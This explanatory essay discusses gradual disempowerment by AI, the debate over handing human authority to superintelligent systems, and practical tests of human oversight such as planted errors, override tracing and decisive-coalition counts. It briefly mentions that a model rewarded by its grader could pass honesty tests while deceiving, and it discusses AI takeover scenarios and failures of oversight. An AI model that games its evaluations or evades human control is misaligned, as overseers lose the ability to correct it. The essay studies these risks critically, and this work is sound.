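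He also objects that the loss would differ between countries. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers more strongly, while China's government controls both AI and what people may say about it. Some countries might limit AI, others might embrace it, and some might fall into open conflict. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which just expecting very powerful AI leads people to change the course of AI. A prediction of gradual disempowerment could therefore lead people to prevent it.

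These are good reasons to doubt that people everywhere would lose power smoothly and at the same time, but weaker reasons to expect a good outcome. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to make a late revolt much harder than an early one.

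### The evidence so far

Labour's share of income shows little sign of the change yet. The American figures that Kulveit and colleagues cited in January 2025 are remarkably stable. The share could still fall quickly, since most of the AI systems that can do a week's work unaided are newer than those figures.

Young workers may already feel some effect. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others that estimates a 16% loss of early-career employment in jobs exposed to AI, with no change for experienced workers. Companies may be hiring fewer beginners because AI does their work, though a study of this kind can't easily rule out other causes. Irwin and colleagues also cite the same 2025 paper, by Hampole and others, for the view that AI creates jobs and for evidence that it reduces demand for labour. AI can do both, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether mass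 unemployment will follow.

A fall in labour's share wouldn't be enough to confirm the hypothesis, because workers' loss of influence might not be permanent. From about 1790 to 1830, British wages stagnated while output per worker grew rapidly. Workers later recovered, though too late for many who had lived through the stagnation.

AI can now take over cultural roles that only people used to have. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which readers preferred AI's poems to people's. Jedlička describes a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and others in which children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and turned to the robots for comfort when separated from their mothers. These findings don't show that people have lost influence over what their culture values.

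Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that such a loss of influence would be hard to notice, because culture shapes what people want and their wants would change along with it. This could well be true, but it would be as hard to test as Lukes's theory of power.

There is even less evidence about government. Officials have used algorithms for years, often with the weak human oversight that Green criticised, and AI now drafts contracts and analyses legal documents. But Kulveit and colleagues describe AI that writes laws or decides court cases as a future possibility.

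Opinions about the danger differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain.

### What would count for or against it

Rising wages, regular elections and contented citizens are all compatible with the early stages of gradual disempowerment, so people who believe in this risk need to say what evidence would count against it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful standard. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise how AI operates, and have no realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI is not enough. A hospital that has dismissed its booking staff depends on its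 scheduling agent, but it could hire and train new staff within a few months.

The hypothesis would gain support if governments became less responsive to ordinary voters as their revenue from wages fell, especially in countries that had been stable democracies. It would gain more if people tried to take decisions back from AI and failed, even though the law supported them and no AI resisted. It would lose support if voters in such countries kept winning expensive things that neither the government nor the AI companies wanted to give them. It would also lose support if a ministry withdrew a bad AI system and restored its human staff at a reasonable cost.

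Comparing countries could test the claim that competition pushes people to hand important decisions to AI. If a country required people to make those decisions and still kept up with its rivals, the pressure would be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues believe. If its companies lost their customers to foreign firms run by AI, and its government then dropped the requirement, the claim would be right, even though every AI involved had done its job.

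## Whether people should hand decisions to AI that decides better

Competition is one reason a country might let AI make its important decisions. Another is that AI might make them better. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, attributes to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others the view that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be foolish, and perhaps immoral, for people to keep control. Amodei rejects part of her account, but the argument deserves attention whoever holds it. It has four steps:

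1. AI will decide some matters better than people.
2. If people keep those decisions, some of them will die or live worse lives than they need to.
3. No other value outweighs that cost.
4. People should therefore hand those decisions over.

### From driving a car to writing a budget

Defenders of the argument point to self-driving cars. Suppose 10,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and AI drivers would cut that to 2,000. If a law protected everyone's right to drive, 8,000 more people would die each year, many of them pedestrians and passengers. Few people care enough about driving themselves to defend such a law.

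But driving is an unusually easy case. Nearly everyone agrees that a good journey ends at the right address with nobody hurt, and with millions of journeys a day, people can soon tell whether AI drives better. The passenger still chooses where to go, and a blind passenger can travel alone by car for the first time. If a software update makes the cars dangerous, the government can take them off the road the same day, as long as enough people can still drive. Letting AI drive is a form of delegation that empowers most of the people who use it.

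Finding out whether AI decides better is much harder with a national budget. Suppose an AI would write a better budget than the finance ministry in six years out of ten, and that experts could always tell afterwards which was better. They would have to compare about 150 budgets, which would take 150 years at one a year, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that record from a coin toss by the usual standard of statistical significance. They could go faster by comparing single spending decisions or the budgets of many towns, but the effects of a new school, for example, may take twenty years to appear.

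A law can also change who makes the next law, whereas a car journey doesn't affect who chooses the next destination. An AI that set the rules for elections or its own budget would be deciding how easily people could overrule it later.

### What "better" means, and who decides

People disagree about what a budget is for. Suppose one budget would save 400 lives and build 10,000 homes, and another would save 300 lives and build 14,000 homes. An AI could forecast both outcomes perfectly, but nobody could say which is better without deciding whether 100 lives matter more than 4,000 homes.

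Someone who favors handing decisions to AI can reply that governments often choose plans worse than either alternative. If the ministry's own plan would save 290 lives and build 9,000 homes, both alternatives are better, whatever weight one gives to lives or homes. An AI that found such alternatives would help even a parliament that agreed on little. But parliament could still choose between them, so this supports asking AI for options but not letting it decide.

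The AI might also work out people's values for itself. Mills cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei describes a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on a basis "derived from human values". But human values conflict, so somebody would have to decide how much a tenant's wishes count against a landlord's. If the AI decided that too, it would be making a highly political choice.

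Even where everyone agrees on the aim, people may prefer to govern themselves when someone else would do it better. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence from Britain, preferred "self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". Amodei seems to share some of this feeling. According to Mills, he expects people to want to "stay in charge" of many decisions, including some that AI would make better. Anyone with this preference rejects the premise that no other value outweighs the benefit of better decisions.

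Colonial rule is an imperfect comparison, because colonial powers governed largely for their own benefit, while the argument from competence concerns an AI that would govern for people's benefit. People also find it easier to praise danger when somebody else faces it. A parent whose child is dying of a curable disease might not accept that the country's self-government was worth the delay in treatment. Many democracies already compromise by letting an independent central bank set interest rates, because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections. But parliament can abolish the bank or change its instructions, so citizens give up some influence over each decision but keep control over who decides.

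The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a different objection in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2024). He applies Pettit's account of domination to a superintelligence that only ever helps people, and compares the people in its care to pets. Mills quotes Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, as saying that after superintelligence people will be "like pet Labradors".

One could reply to Sparrow's objection that many people already have worse masters than a kind AI. Someone living under a cruel dictator might gladly exchange him for one, and the objection doesn't show that she would be wrong. A more ambitious reply is that a constitution could prevent a governing AI from interfering at will, but someone would have to enforce it. If people could enforce it, they would have kept control and merely delegated decisions to the AI, but if only other AI systems could, people would depend on the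 goodwill of those systems.

### The price of being unable to reverse a mistake

The AI might also turn out to be worse than it looked. Suppose a country is considering whether to let an AI run its health service for the next hundred years. There is a 95% chance that the AI is as good as it seems, in which case it adds one unit of welfare a year, and a 5% chance that it has a hidden flaw and does ten units of harm a year. If the country can't take the decision back, it can expect

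0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 units

If it can take the decision back, and would notice the flaw after two years, it can expect

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 20 = 94 units

Even if the country had to give up half of the AI's benefits to keep the ability to reverse a decision, it would still do slightly better than with a permanent handover. The usual objection is that delay can also do irreversible harm, since patients may die while officials check the AI's work. That is true, and it limits how much of the benefits is worth giving up to keep this ability, though in this example the limit is high.

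The result depends on how soon people notice the flaw. If they noticed it only after ninety years, the expected benefit would fall to 50 units, hardly more than if the decision could not be reversed. The result also depends on the 5% chance of a flaw. If that chance were one in a thousand, being able to reverse the decision would add only about one unit, and the trouble of supervising the AI could easily outweigh that gain.

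So the case for a permanent handover depends on being almost certain that the AI can be trusted. The blogger Scott Alexander accepts this condition. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes his view that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction "for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how anyone could be sure it was aligned. Current evidence gives her doubt some support, since a model that has learned to give the answers its grader rewards could pass every test of its honesty. Without near-certainty, people have reason to delegate more decisions to AI that decides better, and to put considerable effort into being able to take those decisions back.

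### The dispute of November 2026

Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. She cited people familiar with internal discussions. She also listed public remarks by Amodei. In February he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That month he also argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to human scientists.

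An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei responded the day the report came out. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by the report.

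Executives at rival companies had already opposed handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control without substantially changing what they built.

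Mills's claim about the employees and Amodei's claim about himself can both be true. Amodei's quoted remarks concern particular kinds of decision, and none recommends giving AI authority over society as a whole. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Amodei's reply matches his earlier public statements and calls the Axios framing uncharitable. The most embarrassing item in Mills's report is a slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that the company fully approved it. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at Anthropic, has also disavowed handing control to AI.

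In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that people could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He also cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. This figure is at best an informed guess, and it leaves unclear what those people would hand over or when.

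The companies are building more similar things than these exchanges suggest. They all sell agents that do more and more work without supervision, while saying that people should stay in charge. Altman and Brockman have proposed a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes, but they haven't said where it should be. Amodei says automation should slow or stop where it threatens severe job losses or where AI would build its successors without adequate human supervision.

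### Whether completing tasks can become governing

Amodei's defence depends on distinguishing an AI that governs society from one that completes a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. The distinction is sound for most single cases. Mowshowitz observes that he obviously gives AI some decision-making power whenever he lets it write a program for him, but nobody would call that a transfer of sovereignty.

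Whether people should hand decisions to AI is less clear when many tasks add up. Driving one car is a task, but suppose one company's AI drives 500,000 cars in a city and finds that a side street saves each passenger thirty seconds. It might send 20,000 cars a day past a primary school. Every passenger gets where she asked to go, but the AI has also made a traffic decision that would normally belong to the city council. No passenger could correct that decision by choosing a different destination.

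The American political scientist Michael Lipsky described something similar in human government. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that the everyday decisions of police officers, teachers and welfare workers in effect become public policy, whatever the written rules are. Suppose an AI settles a million benefit claims a year and the rules leave 2% of them, or 20,000, to its judgement. If it always reads "reasonable effort to find work" strictly, welfare policy becomes strict without any minister announcing it.

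Human officials also have such discretion, but they use it differently, so a strict official in one town may have a lenient colleague in the next. A single model would apply the same interpretation everywhere. That is fairer in one respect, and mistakes are easier to correct if somebody notices them, but the model's tendencies would affect everyone, as a law does.

A task can also contain a political decision from the start. A minister who tells an AI to halve homelessness for less than $2 billion has set it a task with a clear measure of success, but to complete it the AI must choose whose land to buy and which families wait longest. Whether the AI is governing therefore depends less on whether it was given a task than on how many conflicts between people the instruction leaves it to settle. By this test, an AI that decides who gets the first ten thousand doses of a cancer drug is closer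 to governing than one that designs the drug.

Amodei recognises that giving AI some tasks can affect whether people stay in control. He wants people to meaningfully supervise AI that develops later AI, because capabilities could otherwise grow faster than people can control or adapt to them. Autonomous weapons, which he thinks democracies may one day need, raise a similar problem, since whoever commands an army can usually decide who governs.

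In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi deny that even artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area) promises a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, AI systems will keep working alongside officials who can object. But even with those officials in place, people might lose control of government by handing AI one task after another, without ever deciding to give up control. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science.

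### The argument from inevitability

Some people expect a handover without thinking it desirable. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option for humanity after superintelligence, which he thought nobody could now stop. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls this expectation the "silent consensus". *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, presents his own views, not necessarily his employer's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good.

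The intuition that a handover is inevitable rests on the idea that an organisation which lets AI decide will outperform one that waits for people, so the others must copy it or disappear. Unlike the argument from competence, this predicts a handover without giving anyone a reason to want one. If a handover were certain, the only useful question would be on what terms it happened.

Ball rejects the consensus partly on the evidence so far. He argues that if its adherents had heard a description of today's AI five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment and human disempowerment than has happened. This is a fair point against their timing, but weaker evidence against the outcome they predict, because companies may need years to reorganise around a new technology. Ball concedes that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism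 may have to go.

People have been wrong before about what competition would force on them. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior calculated that English cotton mills earned their whole net profit in the last hour of the working day, so that a shorter day would ruin them. Ten years later, Parliament limited women and young people in the mills to ten hours a day, and the industry kept growing. Senior had assumed that workers would produce as much per hour however tired they were. People could make a similar mistake about AI if firms run by it need human judgement more than their owners expect, though this is less likely if the AI is more capable.

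Much depends on what a company or country gains by holding out when others do. The firms that replaced their clerks saved money whatever the other firms did, and in such cases only a binding rule helps. But suppose a country gains 10 if it keeps important decisions in human hands and its rivals do too, loses 20 if it does so alone, and gets 0 if it hands them over. Let q be the chance that its rivals hold out. Holding out is worthwhile when

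10 × q − 20 × (1 − q) > 0

which requires q to be above two-thirds. A government that puts q at 70% will hold out, and one that puts it at 60% won't. In a world like this, the belief that a handover is inevitable could bring it about, and a credible promise between rivals could prevent it.

AI might make it easier or harder for states to reach agreements. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, an online essay, imagines small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race. Or they might rush to commit to threats before their rivals could, and states with weaker diplomats might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trick.

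Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Ball. He dislikes the idea of a handover, but he thinks every alternative he has heard, other than not building superintelligence, is worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using aligned AI to monitor other AI and keep misaligned systems too weak to threaten the world. By Mowshowitz's account, this would require capping the rate of progress, and Barak knows of no good way to do that. Even if Mowshowitz is right, a handover follows only if somebody builds superintelligence, which a few companies and governments still have to decide to do.

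### Choosing to give up control

People could perhaps hand over power freely, by a fair vote after years of debate, and stopping them might seem to deny them control. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked a similar question, whether a person may sell himself into slavery. Mill thought that others should normally respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, but that someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty. He concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". The same reasoning applies to a vote for a permanent handover, because it would be the last time people exercised control.

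The American philosopher Robert Nozick disagreed, writing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. People also make other choices they can't undo, such as having a child or donating a kidney, and few would say these make them unfree. Mill could answer that a parent has fewer options but still runs her own life. A nun who vows obedience may be the closest comparison, since she gives another person authority over almost everything she does. But if she leaves the convent, the law will not force her to return.

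Humanity also can't consent the way one person can. If 90% of people voted for a handover, the other 10% would lose control without agreeing to it, and unlike the losing side in an ordinary election, they couldn't reverse the result by winning a later one. Teslo finds it hard to see how most of humanity would get to consent at all, since the people now discussing a handover are mostly at a few companies in one city.

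People not yet born can't vote either. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, roughly 26 billion people would be born in the two centuries after a handover, more than three times as many as are alive today. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that no generation may bind the next. He worked out from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that.

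Nobody followed his advice, partly because every generation shapes the next one's choices whatever it does. A generation that refused to hand decisions to AI might leave its grandchildren with cancers that an AI would have cured. But grandchildren who inherit a bad constitution can amend it, or overthrow it if it forbids amendment, because it works only while people obey it. An AI with its own factories and police might not need anyone's obedience, so they might be unable to overthrow it.

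Jefferson's idea of an expiry date suits AI better than it suited constitutions. A country could give an AI authority over its health service for ten years, and that authority would then lapse unless voters renewed it. Mill discussed a similar proposal by the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time. But the expiry date would protect voters only if people could run the hospitals without the AI as soon as its term ended. If the last doctors who knew how had retired in the sixth year, voters would have to renew the AI's authority in the tenth, even if the vote were free and fair.

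## Tests that could tell empowerment from loss of control

Before voting to renew an AI's authority over their hospitals, people would want to know whether it had left them more or less powerful. They couldn't tell from how much the hospitals used it, because the AI would be involved in almost everything whether it had empowered doctors or taken their decisions away.

A measurement helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other:

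likelihood ratio = P(measurement | empowerment) / P(measurement | loss of control)

Heavy use of AI is about as likely in either case, so the ratio is close to 1 and the voters learn almost nothing. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, makes this objection to many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment. If AI writes everyone's code, programmers may have lost control of their software, or they may be getting a lot of valuable work done. The same problem affects *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website that collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and the state. If AI drafts every law in a country, legislators may be getting better drafts, or they may have stopped reading them.

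The forum post suggests adding interviews and asking people whether they feel disempowered. Their answers are useful, but users often approve of exchanges that could distort their judgement. The post also mentions "rubber-stamping", where people approve an AI's decisions without judging them, which is a more direct sign of whether they are in control. Someone can test for it by sending reviewers examples they should reject and checking whether they do.

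### Five tests

People can also lose control in ways that have nothing to do with careless review, so rubber-stamping needs some companions.

| Test | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| Does a different human choice change the outcome? | When a person overrules the AI, her decision takes effect | Her objection goes into a file and the AI's decision stands |
| Does the person understand the options? | She can predict roughly what each would lead to, and think of others | She takes whatever is at the top of the list |
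| Can people manage if the AI is withdrawn? | The important work continues, perhaps slowly | The work stops, or continues with serious mistakes |
| Can they reverse the delegation at tolerable cost? | They could take the work back for good within a known time and budget | They have the right to take it back but could not afford to |
| Has anyone else lost power? | Other people can do at least as much as before | The user's gain comes at their expense |

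Someone can manage without an AI for a while and still be unable to leave it. Ruth might be able to pay her own bills if her AI agent broke down for a week, but the company running it might hold ten years of her records and refuse to release them. The hospital that dismissed its booking staff would have the opposite problem. Its bookings would be in chaos on the first day without the AI, but it could have new staff within months.

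An AI that did nothing would pass all five tests, because they only show whether people have kept control and whether others are worse off as a result. Evidence of empowerment must also include something that people can now bring about and couldn't before.

### Twenty changes in a thousand decisions

Suppose a benefits office has an AI draft 1,000 decisions a month, and its officials change 20 of them. The AI may have made 22 mistakes, of which the officials caught 20, or it may have made 100, leaving 80 people with the wrong decision. The officials change 2% of the drafts in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how many mistakes they miss. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for organisations that use algorithms, treats the rate at which reviewers reject an algorithm's output as only a starting point for investigation.

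Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes comparing that rate with the machine's measured error rate. A person who never overrules a machine that is known to make mistakes isn't reviewing its work. But the office doesn't know how many mistakes its AI makes, because it relies on the officials to find them.

Planting errors gets around this. A supervisor mixes 50 drafts with known mistakes into the month's work, doesn't tell the officials which they are, and withdraws any they miss before a claimant is affected. Say the officials catch 45. If they are equally good at spotting real errors, the 20 drafts they corrected were about 90% of the real errors:

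real errors ≈ 20 / 0.9 ≈ 22

About two wrong decisions got through. If they catch only 10 of the planted errors, the same calculation gives

real errors ≈ 20 / 0.2 = 100

so about 80 got through, and the officials are mostly rubber-stamping. Fifty is a small sample, and officials who caught 10 might really catch anywhere from about 11% to 33% of such errors. That would put the number of real errors between about 60 and 180. But even at the favourable end, they would be missing two errors out of three.

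Researchers sometimes have to assume what share of errors reviewers will correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags possible errors in American food benefits for a person to check. It assumes that each check takes five minutes and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they look at. If they corrected only 20%, the same checks would fix a quarter as many errors. At five minutes each, one official would need 83 hours to read 1,000 drafts. If an office allowed only two days, it could guess that the official would miss many errors, without planting any as a test.

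Regulators have begun to recommend such tests. The Dutch Data Protection Authority calls them "mystery-shopping". The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment for EU institutions, includes regular "anomaly injections" and a record of how accurately and quickly people respond.

An official who rejected every draft would catch all 50 planted errors, so the office also has to count how many correct drafts its officials spoil. Careful officials can also score low. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials of scientific peer review. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training helped only modestly. To learn why scores are low, the office could give the same 50 drafts to a few officials with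 plenty of time. If they caught 40 errors, the other officials probably need a lighter workload. If they caught only 12, the drafts may not contain enough information for anyone to judge them, and the office would have to change what it shows its officials.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A supervisor at the benefits office could easily plant a wrong date of birth, but the most harmful real error in a draft might be leaving out a letter from the claimant's doctor.

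Ghanem offers a way to check for this difference, which for the benefits office would be

ratio = share of the AI's own errors that officials miss / share of planted errors that they miss

If officials miss the AI's own errors at the same rate as the planted ones, the ratio is 1 and the planted errors were a fair substitute. If they miss 60% of the AI's own errors but 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3 and the test overstates how well they catch the AI's mistakes. To measure how many of the AI's own errors officials miss, a separate team would have to decide a random sample of claims from scratch, without seeing the AI's drafts. This is slow, but a few hundred claims a year might be enough.

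An average can also hide poor review of one type of decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring process in which a manager considers the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Benefits officials might likewise study approvals, because they cost money, and accept refusals with little checking. If they caught 24 of 25 wrong approvals and 6 of 25 wrong refusals, they would catch 60% of errors overall, but most of the people wrongly refused help would get no real review.

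### The rest of the benefits office

Officials who catch 45 errors out of 50 may still be unable to correct them. When public employment offices in Poland introduced a profiling algorithm, the staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change. A trainer told staff that the ministry would check their corrections and that they would have to "explain themselves". According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, staff rarely overruled the algorithm because they feared punishment. They had formal authority to overrule it but little effective authority. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises the same objection to tests that use planted errors, which can show whether people notice a problem but not whether fear of liability or a slow institution stops them from acting on it.

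*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to alter outcomes. In the benefits office, this would mean tracing the 45 corrections through to the payment system. If a manager had restored the AI's draft in 15 of those cases to meet a deadline, the officials would have changed the outcome in only 30 of the 50 cases. But the Dutch regulator warns that monitoring reviewers may make them less willing to question an algorithm. It would help if the office used the results to improve the process, not to punish individuals.

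To test whether officials understand their options, the office could ask them to predict what the AI would decide if one fact changed, such as the claimant working two more hours a week. An official whose predictions are usually right understands what she is approving. The forum post similarly argues that artists are more empowered when they can realise a particular vision than when they pick from whatever an image generator produces. Officials could also write down their own decision before they see the AI's, as Ghanem recommends. This would show whether they had considered options beyond the approval or refusal the AI offered, such as a partial award or a phone call about a missing document.

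Next, the office switches the AI off for a week, or gives each official a few claims a month to decide without it. Speed is a poor measure of how well officials manage without the AI. If they decide claims at 40% of the usual rate but get 95% right, they could keep the office running by taking urgent cases first. If they work at 90% of the usual rate but get 70% right, they would look better on the first day but would leave hundreds of people with the wrong payment.

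Whether the office can take the work back permanently depends mostly on contracts, records and people. If it could rehire and retrain staff in six months for $3 million, and the AI saves it $2 million a year, it can reasonably keep delegating. If the supplier owns the case records and the last person who could train new officials has retired, taking the work back might cost ten times as much. Managers tend to underestimate such costs, so it would be sensible to take back one small type of claim and measure the cost.

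The claimants may have lost power even if the officials have not. Claimants may get their money sooner but have nobody to argue with. The office could compare how often they succeed in getting mistakes corrected with how often they did in the year before it adopted the AI. But people who keep losing may change how they behave, unlike the simulated bystanders that Yang and colleagues studied. If appeals fall from 60 a month to 20, the decisions may have improved, or claimants may have given up. To find out which, the office would have to re-examine some refusals that nobody appealed against.

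### Measuring a whole society

Nobody can switch off a country's AI for a week to see what happens. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) also report, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the American research organisation RAND, that there are no widely accepted measures of human influence over collective decisions. They propose counting decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

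In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens if AI systems replace the members one at a time.

| AI members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
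| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Two AI members need at least one human vote to form a majority, but three can decide without any. In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion of agency ends with a single minimal coalition deciding everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so it matters who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

AI can also gain influence without a seat on the committee. If it chose which three of forty budget plans an all-human committee considered, the table would still show ten coalitions of people. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, and Boudreaux considers it the subtlest way AI could erode agency, because people would never learn about the options it left out. Someone would have to look for those options, perhaps by having a second team draw up plans independently and comparing the lists.

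In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. These trends are useful, but overrides could fall because people have become less careful or because the AI has improved, as in the benefits office. A national audit office could make the trends more informative by planting errors in a random sample of ministries every year. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

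*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that separate measures of things like oversight, the ability to contest decisions and the capacity to recover may be more informative than a single number. The paper does use a single number, "effective human agency", which runs from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have a great deal. But it is meant as shorthand, not as a calibrated scale, and it doesn't show how influence is distributed. A country where everybody had half the possible influence and one where half the people had all of it could both score 0.5.

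*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes an aggregate measure of the differences in power that AI creates, which policymakers and the public could track over time. It would help show who else has lost power, which a national average hides. But whoever builds such an index has to decide how much weight to give a company's computing power relative to, say, a citizen's right to appeal.

### Smooth trends and irreversible steps

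Suppose the committee of five also appoints its own members, and replaces one person with an AI each year. The human share of seats falls from 100% to 80%, 60% and 40%. Each replacement lowers the share by the same amount, but the third gives the AI members a majority on every decision, including who joins next. The people could have reversed either of the first two appointments by voting together, but after the third they also need an AI member's vote.

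*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people in armed forces might not detect small losses of control until they have already ceded authority. It repeats Kulveit and colleagues' call for research into the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Most of these thresholds are currently unknown. A committee's can be found in its written rules, but there is no such rule for how many experienced officials a ministry can lose before it can no longer train their successors.

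Graphs can also make a loss of influence look more permanent than it is. Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, a line that has fallen for five years may stop falling. And people who haven't recovered their influence by a certain date may still recover it later.

Measuring how far people are from the point of no return would be more useful than measuring how fast they are moving towards it. The committee's margin is the number of seats that people could still give up and keep their majority, which is two at the start and zero once AI holds two seats. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters. A cap of two AI seats would meet that requirement on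 the committee, but it would not limit the influence of an AI that writes the agenda.

### What evidence can and cannot settle

Evidence can settle whether the officials catch 45 planted errors or 10, and whether a claimant who wins an appeal gets paid. People who disagree about much else could check these results together and agree on them.

People could also agree on every fact and still disagree about whether someone is empowered. A commenter on the forum post asks whether people in Iain Banks's Culture novels are empowered or pets. They live in a generous civilisation but have no actual power over the Minds, the AI systems that run it. As with the comfortable citizen who has no vote, the answer depends on the definition of empowerment. The tests could establish what the Minds allow and whether anyone could overrule them, but not which definition to use.

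Other disagreements are about values. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions, which can't all be satisfied at once. Suppose 90% of applicants from one group qualify for a benefit and 60% from another, perhaps because more people in the second group do casual work and have no payslips. An AI that applied the rules perfectly would refuse 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. It would be equally accurate for both groups but have unequal refusal rates. An official who wanted equal refusal rates would have to overrule correct decisions. The office can't score the official's decisions until somebody decides which kind of fairness it wants.

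The benefits office also has to choose a pass mark. Catching 80% of errors might be good enough for a heating allowance but not for decisions that could leave a family homeless. Ghanem leaves such thresholds to a named person who answers for the results. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an organisation justifies it only afterwards. The office should therefore write down its pass mark before the supervisor plants the first error.
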